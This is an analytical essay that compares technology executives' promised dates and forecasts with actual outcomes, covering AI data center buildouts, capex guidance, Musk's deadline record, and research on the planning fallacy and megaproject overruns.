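- Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, with 76 MW

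That is a total of 361 MW. By 18 January 2026 Prometheus had 339 MW, which raises the total to 624 MW, or 750 to 870 MW of facility power. Epoch AI tracks less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so Meta may well have added the rest at sites Epoch doesn't cover. Whether Meta kept its promise is unproven, and it may have done so a few weeks late.

Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta's Prometheus cluster would come online in 2026. Meta opened the first part early, in October 2025. To save time, it put some of the chips in weatherproof tents and in other companies' buildings. Zuckerberg also called Prometheus the first of several "multi-GW" clusters, but it hasn't reached one gigawatt of IT power yet.

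| Date | Prometheus IT power (MW) |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 76 |
| January 2026 | 339 |
| May 2026 | 493 |
| August 2026 | 562 |
| Late November 2026 | 676 |

The latest figure, from Epoch AI's overview, is equivalent to 810 to 950 MW of facility power. In September Epoch AI had projected 785 MW of IT power by 30 October, so either Meta is building more slowly than the satellite images suggested or Epoch AI has revised its estimate for some of the buildings. In the same July 2025 post, Zuckerberg cited an analysis in which Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than a gigawatt. Amazon's campus for Anthropic and xAI's Colossus 2 both reached that size first.

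Zuckerberg's forecast for Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana, is too vague to score, because he said it would be able to grow to 5 GW "over several years". Epoch AI expects the site to have about 1.7 GW of IT power at the start of 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a lease that begins in 2029.

### New Carlisle and Fairwater

In April 2024 Amazon announced that it would invest $11 billion in data centers near New Carlisle, Indiana. The campus now runs Anthropic's models on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It had 398 MW of IT power in June 2025, 626 MW that December, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW by the autumn. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, a campus of that size would cost about $39 billion, or 3.5 times the announced sum. Amazon has surely spent far more than $11 billion, even if its own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's.

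In October 2025, Amazon said Anthropic would be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Amazon probably met that target by a small margin. Epoch AI rates Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 818,000 H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the campus has about 1.25 million of them, each needing roughly 830 watts of IT power. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle and two other Amazon sites that serve Anthropic, in Mississippi and Pennsylvania, had about 957 MW between them, which is enough for 1.15 million chips. This estimate assumes that all three sites use the same chips.

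Microsoft calls its largest AI data centers Fairwater. The one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, stands on land cleared for Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer whose founder, Terry Gou, promised a $10 billion screen factory and 13,000 jobs there in 2017 and delivered very little of either. In September 2025 Microsoft said the data center would open in early 2026. In April 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that it had come online that month, "six weeks ahead of schedule", which implies a scheduled opening in late May or early June. Microsoft must therefore have pushed back the schedule after September. If "early" meant the first quarter, the site opened about two weeks late. Epoch AI puts the first phase at 369 MW of IT power and expects the site to reach 2,263 MW in May 2028.

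A second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, opened in October 2025 with 321 MW and had 636 MW by June 2026. It has grown more slowly than outsiders expected. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would each reach a gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch's later estimates, assuming that a site's facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power.

| Site | Forecast | Reached | Months late |
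|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not by late November | over 8 |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by late November | over 6 |
| Oracle, Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 | about 4 |

All five were late, even though Epoch AI based these forecasts on images of buildings already under construction and had no reason to flatter the owners. Some of the gap may come from overestimating each building's capacity.

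### Budgets and buildings

So the companies that overspent their budgets were also late with their best-known sites. A company sets its own budget, but the opening date of a data center also depends on utilities, regulators and suppliers. If one building is late, the company can spend the money on another. According to Epoch AI, Google had about 3.3 GW of IT power across 17 sites in late August, and the largest had only 453 MW. A delay at one site could have little effect on its capex, and Google had made no well-known gigawatt-scale promise.

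Capex also rises before computing capacity does, because companies record it when chips arrive, whether or not the chips are running. Microsoft said in July that it had cut the time between arrival and use by nearly half in a year at its largest sites, which adds capacity without raising capex. Late buildings often cost more than planned, so a delay can help push a company's spending above its forecast.

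Microsoft made the only forecast in the capex table that was too high, because some of its rented capacity was delayed. A finance lease counts as capex only when it begins, so late delivery lowers Microsoft's spending. In July Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter to September. It spent $45.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), and cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reported that some contracts for rented AI chips had slipped to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes also reported that IREN, a cloud company that supplies Microsoft, had postponed a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year to 2027.

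US law does little to make any of these forecasts accurate. Microsoft says at the start of its calls that it accepts no duty to update its forecasts, and Meta's press releases contain a similar sentence. Courts protect forecasts that come with proper warnings, as they did with Musk's Model 3 targets. Meta's releases also name Zuckerberg's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts as official channels for news that investors need. He made his gigawatt promise in the same January 2025 post as the first forecast of $60 billion to $65 billion in capex for that year. Meta had to report the spending every quarter, but no rule required it to report the gigawatts.

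Reputation matters more, and it pushes forecasts down. Investors punish a company that misses its revenue forecast, so Nvidia has good reason to leave a margin. They also tend to dislike higher capex. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when it warned of much higher costs in 2026, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*. A year later Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost $500 billion of market value after its results, partly because advertising growth was slowing, as InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reported. Spending is also close to the limit of what the companies can fund from their own income. In June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the capex of five large companies on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. A finance chief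 who expects to spend $200 billion may prefer to forecast $180 billion at first and raise the figure in steps.

Deliberate caution can't be the whole explanation, because capex forecasts were not always too low. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. It then canceled some data center projects and spent $28 billion, a delivered fraction of 0.77. Its forecasts to the same investors have been too low in each finished year since. The most likely reason is that demand for AI computing kept growing faster than its managers expected. If demand fell, their forecasts would probably be too high again.

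## How many promises are kept when all of them are counted

Promises often become famous because they failed, so individual cases are poor evidence of how often executives meet their dates. Several groups have instead tried to count every promise by one person or in one industry. Their results differ widely, mostly because they disagree about which promises to include.

### Musk's record

The largest count is *NYT Analysis* (June 2026), by Grind, Ewing and colleagues at the New York Times. According to NDTV, the reporters reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public remarks from 15 years and found 602 business goals with deadlines. Musk met 19% of them on time, and 35% were late or never met. Another 33% could not be verified, and 13% were not yet due.

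Headlines mostly reported that Musk had met 19% of his goals, but that percentage is based on a total that includes about 78 goals whose deadlines had not arrived. Of the goals that had clearly been met or missed, he met 35%.

| Count | Promises in the total | Met on time | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, all goals | 602 | about 114 | 19% |
| New York Times, goals already due | about 524 | about 114 | 22% |
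| New York Times, clearly met or missed | about 325 | about 114 | 35% |
| Greenberg and M., all predictions | 43 | 7 | 16% |
| Greenberg and M., Musk's companies only | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Dated statements on Tesla autonomy, 2013–2026 | 34 | 3 | 9% |

The goals that can't be verified affect Musk's rate more than the goals that aren't due yet. If he met all the unverifiable goals on time, his rate for goals already due would be 60%, and if he met none, it would be 22%. Companies usually announce their successes, so most goals with no public update have probably failed. The 35% rate may therefore be too high.

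Greenberg and M. got a lower figure with a smaller sample. They searched X for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", and searched Google for news stories and interviews. They also asked OpenAI's AI research tool, Deep Research, to find as many of Musk's predictions as it could, whether right or wrong, and then checked each result by hand. Musk was right on 2 of 17 predictions about Tesla and cars, 2 of 10 about SpaceX, and 1 of 2 about Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He was wrong on all four about X and the Boring Company, his tunneling firm. The other ten predictions, such as a 2012 remark that China's real estate crisis would explode before long, have little to do with infrastructure.

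With a sample of only 43, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%, all below 35%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Greenberg and M. left out anything Musk could make happen at will. If the Times kept some of those goals, its rate would be higher.

Both rates are well below the 50% that Musk says he aims for. If his dates had even odds, he would get 7 or fewer of 43 right only about once in 220,000 tries. That figure overstates the case against him, because many of his predictions overlap and tend to fail together. But even if the 43 amounted to only 15 independent predictions, of which he got two right, a forecaster with even odds would do that badly only about once in 270 tries.

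Greenberg and M. say in Musk's defense that accuracy depends on difficulty, comparing him to an archer who may be shooting from a galloping horse. This is a good point about yes-or-no predictions but a weaker one about dates, because an executive can name a later date for a harder project. Someone who picks dates they are as likely to beat as to miss should finish early half the time, even on hard projects.

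### Selection bias and the decline since 2015

Greenberg and M. worry that journalists report Musk's misses and ignore the dates he meets, which would make the misses easier to find. They think this is more likely for recent predictions, because the press has become more hostile to him. To check, they published an early version and asked readers for predictions the two had overlooked. Thousands of people saw it, and the results barely changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because readers probably remember the same well-known failures.

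The Times count should suffer less from this problem. According to FlowingData, the reporters worked from Musk's posts on X and Tesla's earnings calls, so they found each goal before they knew how it had turned out. But their total counts repeated promises separately. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's Missed Goal Habit Is Only Getting Worse* reports that more than 60 of the goals concern autonomous driving and that Musk mentioned Mars targets 19 times. Even if all 60 autonomy goals were clear misses, leaving them out would only raise the rate from 35% to about 43%.

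The Daily Beast also gives separate figures for about 150 SpaceX goals. SpaceX completed 32% of them within a year of the target date, and 19% were more than a year late or never happened. That is a 63% success rate among goals with a known outcome, compared with 35% for all of Musk's companies. Some of the difference comes from counting SpaceX goals as successes even if they were up to a year late. Some may also come from SpaceX being more reliable, but these percentages aren't enough to separate the two effects.

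The Times also found that Musk's record has worsened. He fulfilled nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015, but met fewer than half of his 2020 goals on schedule. For his overall rate to be as low as 35%, he must have done much worse since 2020, or set most of his goals since then. FlowingData's description of the Times chart suggests that both happened, because Musk has made more promises each year while the number he achieves has changed little in five years.

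Some of this decline may not be real. Goals from 2015 have had 11 years to come true, and accounts of the Times analysis describe them as "completed" or "fulfilled" without specifying that Musk met them on time. Many recent goals are not yet due, and counting them would lower the share achieved. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend of Musk's, blames Musk himself, telling the Times that he has become less careful about the truth. A change in what Musk promises would also lower the share, since robots and driverless taxis are harder to deliver than another car model. Where the promise has stayed the same, as with SpaceX's yearly Falcon launch targets, the record has improved.

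### US data centers due in 2026

Data center projects can be counted across many companies at once, but in 2026 analysts disagreed sharply about the result. In February the data company Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that 5 GW was under construction, while up to 11 GW more showed no sign of it. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so at a normal pace all 11 GW, or 69% of the total, would miss the year. Sightline's estimate was lower, presumably because it expected some projects to speed up. It also found that more than a quarter of 110 projects had slipped the previous year.

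On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, where companies expected about 12 GW of capacity and were building 5 GW. Within days other outlets were reporting that half of all data centers had been canceled, although Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, was still reporting the milder claim in late July.

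A second warning came from SynMax, which analyzes satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report, based on SynMax's data, that major projects would miss their dates by more than three months. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, and checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. One example was OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where only one building was under way in early April. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is building the Milam County site, said their projects were on time.

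Both sides could be right about Shackelford County. The Tom's Hardware article describes 1.4 GW due in the second half of 2026, but the developer expected to hand over only the first of ten buildings by then, and Epoch AI projects completion in late 2028. The campus is about two years late by Epoch AI's projection if all of it was due in 2026, but only a few months late by SynMax's own estimate if just the first building was.

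In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who had pushed back their date for OpenAI's New Mexico campus, replied to the "half delayed" claim. They argued that Sightline mainly tracked large, publicized projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. By their count, the two biggest cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 GW Sightline listed for the entire country. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of the North American capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for *colocation* (data centers that developers build and rent out) had changed by less than 5%.

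A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. These are also net changes, so one site could slip by a year without moving the total if another turned out larger than expected. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. But they wrote that in June, when their forecast had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

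### Projects that were never likely

The SemiAnalysis objection is strongest for projects that had little chance of meeting their dates. The developer Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. APR Energy was still looking for a customer in June 2025 when it announced a 400 MW site in Texas with a first phase due in early 2026. The developer Cloudburst promised 50 MW at San Marcos, Texas, in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2 GW campus. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates list all 1.2 GW as due in 2026, which overstates the capacity affected by any delay 24-fold.

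Counts that start even earlier look worse. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), by analysts at the research firm GlobalData, covers 583 data center projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 90% of them had not started construction, and GlobalData rated only 6% of those as highly likely to go ahead. But an AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, according to the article, so most of these projects can't be late yet. The 149 projects from 2023 that have still not started are better evidence of failure.

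Requests for grid connections inflate apparent demand more than anything else. A developer can ask for power long before it has a tenant or financing, and large operators routinely hold land in several places and then quietly drop some of it. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, while the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Data centers made up over 87% of the requests, or at least 357 GW, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that "phantom" demand. That leaves about 46 GW of more serious projects, still more than half of the state's record demand.

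Texas has since made it harder to file grid connection requests. Senate Bill 6 requires developers to show that they control the site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings have slowed. The fee is less than 0.001% of the cost of a gigawatt data center, so the paperwork probably deters more developers than the fee does. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that such requests nationwide totaled over 500 GW in December 2025 and over 1,000 GW six months later. Even the most optimistic forecast of the capacity that will open in 2026 is about 2% of the later total.

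### How much opened

The most useful evidence in this dispute is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, which checks an old project list against what happened. The list, held by the data firm IIR Energy on 8 September 2025, had 168 projects totaling 11 GW due by the end of June 2026. Companies delivered half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, on time. But SynMax says that about 10 GW opened in total, including 5.3 GW from projects that joined the list after September, although the two parts add up to nearly 11 GW. A forecaster who trusted every date on the September list would have been wrong about half the listed capacity but nearly right about the total.

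This test partly contradicts SemiAnalysis. Half the capacity on the list was late, even though the projects averaged only 65 MW and so were not mainly gigawatt campuses announced for publicity. But many of the delays were predictable. For 12 projects, the reported date was earlier than the earliest date SynMax thought physically possible, and 11 of them missed the reported date. Those 12 averaged about 180 MW, nearly three times the list average, which fits the SemiAnalysis view that large announcements are the least reliable. SynMax mainly measures when construction finishes, though, and a finished building may wait months for power or chips.

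The two firms also disagree about the year as a whole. In *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026), SynMax says that SemiAnalysis and IIR both expect 21 GW to open in the United States in 2026. SynMax found that builders had not yet cleared the land for about 2 GW of that, and that several more gigawatts would have to open sooner than such projects usually do. It had seen land clearing since April 2025 for just under 35 GW of projects, which it thinks cover nearly everything that will open from 2025 to 2027.

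SynMax argues that 21 GW is possible only if it is missing projects, and it sees no evidence of this. But in its own test, about half of the capacity that opened came from projects missing from the earlier list. Still, its lower forecast of 14 to 16 GW looks more likely. If 10 GW opened between September and June, that is about 1 GW a month, or roughly 6 GW in the first half of 2026. Companies would then have to open 2.5 GW a month through December to reach 21 GW, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 GW a month to reach 14 to 16 GW.

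SynMax and SemiAnalysis both have a commercial interest in the answer. SynMax sells a tracking service called Vulcan, which is worth more if announced dates are unreliable, and it emphasizes individual projects that are late. SemiAnalysis sells a data center forecast to investors and technology companies. Its article emphasizes a total that has hardly moved, and is partly an advertisement for how little the forecast has changed. Neither firm has an obvious reason to invent figures, but each chose the measure that favors its product.

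There is no final count for 2026 yet. Epoch AI's latest broad figure for AI sites, from the end of November, is 99 data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. That total includes foreign sites and capacity from earlier years, so it doesn't show how much opened in the United States in 2026. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of the 10.9 GW in the main data center markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, so empty buildings are not the problem.

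### Epoch AI's dates for five sites

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The set is fixed at five, so nobody can improve the score by leaving out unfavorable cases. None of the sites reached 1 GW by its forecast month. The table shows each site's power at the end of that month and its slip ratio, counted from the day of the forecast.

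| Site | Forecast month | Facility power at the end of that month (MW) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | about 750 | 1.6 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 to 690 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 385 to 450 | 1 GW no longer expected |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 to 515 | 2.1 to 3.0, if projections hold |
| Oracle, Abilene | July 2026 | about 590 | 1.3, if all eight buildings are running |

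The median slip ratio is between 1.6 and 1.9. The power figures are Epoch AI's IT estimates multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for xAI, with a range from 1.2 to 1.4 times the estimate for Microsoft and Meta. The Abilene figures use Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building. The Prometheus figure is the least certain because Epoch AI has published two histories of the site. The table uses the one in *Meta Prometheus*, which gives 368 MW of IT power in May. The other gives 493 MW, which would be 590 to 690 MW for the facility.

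The Atlanta forecast failed because Epoch AI got the size wrong. It had called the site "borderline" in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now shows the site complete at 636 MW of IT power, or 760 to 890 MW for the facility, with no further growth projected. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them, so the site may never reach the forecast size.

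New Carlisle, by contrast, may have been on time. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* infers, mainly from how long earlier buildings took, that five more had opened by 23 March 2026. The site would have reached 1 GW by the end of January if its real power was a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate, which is within Epoch AI's usual margin of error. The other four misses are too large for errors in measuring power to explain well, except perhaps at Colossus 2, whose power in late February is uncertain.

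Epoch AI's estimates also change for reasons unrelated to construction. *AI data centers updates* records that on 1 November 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, China, from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents. Five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000, mostly because it had revised its view of which chips were there. Since Epoch AI made both the forecasts and the estimates used to score them, an error in both could hide a missed forecast or make an accurate one look missed.

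The forecasts look better measured from the start of construction. New Carlisle took about 25 months to reach a gigawatt after builders began clearing land in February 2024, compared with the 24 or so that Epoch AI's forecast implied. Abilene took about 29 months instead of 26, if the last two buildings are running. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months instead of the 12 that xAI had projected. These are slip ratios of 1.1 to 1.3. Epoch AI made its forecasts late in each project, when a delay of two or three months was a large share of the time remaining.

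The total was also closer to the forecast than the individual dates were. If all five sites had met their forecasts, together they would have had at least 5 GW of facility power at the end of July 2026. They had about 4.2 to 4.4 GW, or at most 88% of the forecast, because Colossus 2 had passed 1.3 GW and made up for some of the shortfall at the others. The same announcement predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than any other site. By late November it had 1.475 million.

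## Why some promises are kept and others slip

Executives have kept some kinds of promise far more reliably than others. The table sorts the kinds roughly from best to worst.

| Kind of promise | Announced lead | Typical result | What blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus data center | About 1.5 years | Slip ratio 0.2 | Nothing |
| Capital spending for the year | Up to a year | Delivered fraction 1.2 | Nothing |
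| Nvidia's revenue | One quarter | Delivered fraction 1.05 | Nothing |
| Falcon launches in a year | Up to a year | Delivered fraction 0.65 to 2021, 0.98 from 2022 to 2025 | Late satellites, an explosion |
| Car and battery plants by established makers | 1 to 4 years | Slip ratio 1.0 to 1.3 | Slow start-up |
| Chip factories | 3 to 7 years | Slip ratio 1.0 to 2.5, median 1.2 | Too few customers, permits |
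| Stargate data centers | 1 to 1.5 years | Slip ratio 1.3 to 3.4, partly projected | Power, permits |
| Other companies' new rockets | About 5 years | Slip ratio 2.3 | Engineering, funding |
| SpaceX's new rockets and capsules | About 1.5 years | Slip ratio 3.1 | Engineering, safety reviews |
| Driverless taxis | 1.5 to 5 years | Slip ratio 1.6 to over 4.6, some abandoned | Unsafe software |
| New battery processes or new battery makers | 2 to 6 years | Delivered fraction under 0.04 | Low yield |
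| Uncrewed flights to Mars | 2 to 5 years | None flown | Other priorities |

### What separates the top from the bottom

A company's own experience with the kind of work involved best explains whether it keeps its promises. In 2025, under the same managers, SpaceX flew 97% of its forecast Falcon launches but only a fifth of its forecast launches of the newer Starship. Other firms' experience isn't enough. Northvolt chose a process that Asian firms had run for decades and still produced almost nothing. Intel's 18A chip process was new, but it took only 1.1 times as long as promised, perhaps because Intel had been developing new processes for decades.

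xAI looks like an exception, since it had never built a data center before Colossus. But it could buy the difficult parts in standard racks that already worked. New Space Economy attributes its speed to ordinary components that crews can install in parallel, and to the absence of destructive testing and launch licenses. Modular parts are less useful when the part itself doesn't work. A battery plant makes millions of identical cells, yet Tesla's 4680 line fell far short because the company could not make the cathode reliably.

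Permits and power help explain why similar projects finish at different times. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in both Abilene and New Mexico, but only the New Mexico campus is still waiting for an air permit. Regulators have mattered less for new rockets. Starship's fifth flight was reportedly ready in August 2024 and waited until October for Federal Aviation Administration approval, but Starship was already years late.

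Enough money can keep a project going, but it doesn't do much to keep it on schedule. Britishvolt and Northvolt ran out of cash. Microsoft and Meta had plenty, but their Atlanta and Ohio sites still haven't reached a gigawatt, which Epoch AI expected them to do by May 2026.

The length of the lead has mixed effects. Musk did better on his short-range Tesla autonomy promises than on the longer ones. With rockets, longer leads go with lower slip ratios. New Space Economy fitted a line to eight SpaceX milestones:

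actual lead = 1.96 × announced lead + 1.13 years.

By this formula, a rocket promised in one year takes 3.1 years, and one promised in five takes 10.9, or 2.2 times as long as promised. Other companies announced their rockets about five years ahead, and their median ratio was 2.3. Their longer lead times could therefore explain the whole gap between their ratio and SpaceX's. The comparison is rough because none of the SpaceX promises was made much more than three years ahead.

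Comparing cases can help separate the effect of who makes a promise from the effect of what is promised. Musk was early with the first Colossus, on time with Tesla's Shanghai factory and very late with robotaxis. Google, Ford, GM, Lyft and Uber also missed their driverless-car dates. Musk's overall score is low partly because he makes so many promises about things nobody has done before.

### The planning fallacy

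In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. They argued that a forecaster can use information about the steps of the particular project (the *inside view*) or about how long similar projects took (the *outside view*). People mostly take the inside view, and a plan rarely includes time for problems that nobody has thought of.

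Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this idea in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 Canadian students who were finishing an honors thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a slip ratio of 1.6. Four others had still not finished two semesters later, so the true average time is higher. Fewer than half of the students met even the date they had given for the case in which everything went as poorly as possible. Their forecasts were still informative, because those who predicted a later date generally finished later (correlation 0.77).

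In another study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% about past problems. They tended to blame temporary causes more for their own past delays than for a friend's. Engineers may make the same mistake. After three Starship failures in a row, Musk expected the next three flights to come faster.

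Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling their past record removed the students' optimistic bias only when they also worked out the finishing date it implied and described how they might end up finishing then. Their errors were still as large as before, because some students were now too pessimistic.

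Outsiders can be too pessimistic as well. Other students predicted that these students would take 8.5 days to finish on average, but they took 6.8. Lux Research made a similar mistake when it forecast that Tesla would sell about 240,000 cars in 2020, less than half the real number. But outsiders who take the inside view can be too optimistic. Epoch AI based its forecasts largely on each site's progress, and none of the five sites reached a gigawatt by the date it forecast.

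Studies of students doing homework are weak evidence about executives building rockets. However, Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take, even though this was repeat work. Groups may do worse than individuals. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that business students were even more optimistic when they made predictions together.

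The planning fallacy probably accounts for only part of the delay in new rockets. The slip ratios in the student experiments ran from about 1.2 to 1.8, close to those of Abilene or a typical chip factory and well below SpaceX's 3.1. Students also knew how to do their assignments, while an engineer planning a new rocket can't include problems that nobody has discovered yet. SpaceX's Falcon forecasts may have improved because, after many launches, the plans already included the usual delays.

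### Flyvbjerg's records of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor emeritus at Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), only 8.5% met their initial estimates for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. More than 8.5% must have finished on time, because some punctual projects went over budget. Businesses misjudge big investments as often as governments do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023).

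*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared cost overruns across 11,011 projects of 23 types. It measured each overrun after adjusting for inflation, starting from the final decision to invest.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
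| Pipelines | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

The paper attributes the pattern to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on each other and only weakly on anything outside. A solar farm repeats one panel thousands of times, so builders get faster with practice and one bad panel doesn't hold up the rest. Most nuclear plants are largely custom-made. The four types at the top of the table, which the paper classifies as modular, averaged a 12% overrun, against 54% for the other 19.

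The gap between modular and other projects is larger for extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted curves to the projects that went over budget, in which the share costing more than *x* times the estimate falls in proportion to *x*^−α, so a higher α makes extreme overruns rarer. They found an α of 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for the rest. The curves imply that, among projects that cost at least 1.5 times their estimate, 16% of the modular ones and 51% of the others cost at least three times their estimate. When α is below 1, the curve has no finite average, so one new extreme overrun can greatly change the average calculated from earlier projects.

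The test of modularity is partly circular. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no way to measure modularity, so they ranked the project types by overrun and classified the four with the lowest overruns as modular, which included pipelines at 14% but not roads at 15%. Information technology projects make up about half of the nonmodular projects, and without them the average overrun for that group falls from 54% to about 33%.

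Size is a competing explanation to modularity. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes an older study in which smaller projects had smaller overruns. The average solar or wind project in that study was under 40 MW, and the average nuclear plant was almost 1,000 MW. Among the data centers, Colossus slightly favors modularity because it was both large and fast, but it is only one project. The finding about solar itself is more secure. The Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025) used a separate dataset and found that solar and transmission projects often finished early or under budget. Flyvbjerg says in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* that wind and solar tend to finish on time.

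Nuclear plants take 65% longer than planned on average, a slip ratio of 1.65, according to a passage from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book reproduced in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. Nuclear power is among the worst project types in Flyvbjerg's records, yet its schedules appear to slip less than SpaceX's.

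Much of this difference probably comes from the date each forecast is measured from. By the final investment decision, a nuclear project normally has a design, a site and a budget. Technology executives often give dates before they have any of these. They also promise shorter timelines, which inflates the slip ratio. Technology companies may therefore seem unusually optimistic partly because they announce early. The New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene data centers fit this explanation, with slip ratios of only 1.1 to 1.3 when measured from the start of construction.

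### Optimism on purpose

Some executives may know that their dates are too early. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarizes Flyvbjerg's two main explanations, that planners fool themselves and that they deliberately underestimate costs to sell the project. Both produce the same inaccurate forecasts, so a late project alone is not evidence of either.

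The cases show several motives for making such promises. Northvolt raised about $15 billion for factories it had promised but could not run. Developers ask for grid connections before they have tenants because the request holds their place in line. Musk said in 2016 that he needed the "impossible" July 2017 date for the Model 3 to put pressure on suppliers. In January 2024 he predicted that other carmakers would probably realize that year that they should license Tesla's self-driving software, which was a sales pitch as well as a forecast.

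Executives may also set early dates to recruit engineers or discourage rivals, but this is harder to show. In 2018 Musk said that Tesla would have full self-driving the next year and that he didn't think anyone else was on track to do so. The remark could serve either purpose, but he may simply have believed it.

The direction of the errors suggests that companies forecast more cautiously when a miss would do them more harm. If they were simply optimistic, they would overestimate revenue about as readily as construction speed. But Nvidia beat its own revenue forecast eight quarters in a row. If its forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the quarters were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

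Capital spending is less useful for this test, because the planning fallacy, deliberately low forecasts and growing demand could each explain why Google, Amazon and Meta spent more than they first forecast.

### Do ambitious deadlines speed things up?

Musk defended the July 2017 date by saying that Tesla would finish later without it. Buehler and colleagues found some support for the idea that earlier deadlines lead people to finish sooner. Half the students assigned the computer exercise had one week to finish it and half had two, and both groups had to meet their deadline to get course credit. The first group finished after 4.3 days on average and the second after 9.1, although the work took only about an hour.

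Forecasts alone did not have this effect. The students who applied their past record to the exercise predicted a later finish than the others but didn't finish significantly later. In another of the studies, 81% of students with an outside deadline for a school project met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted.

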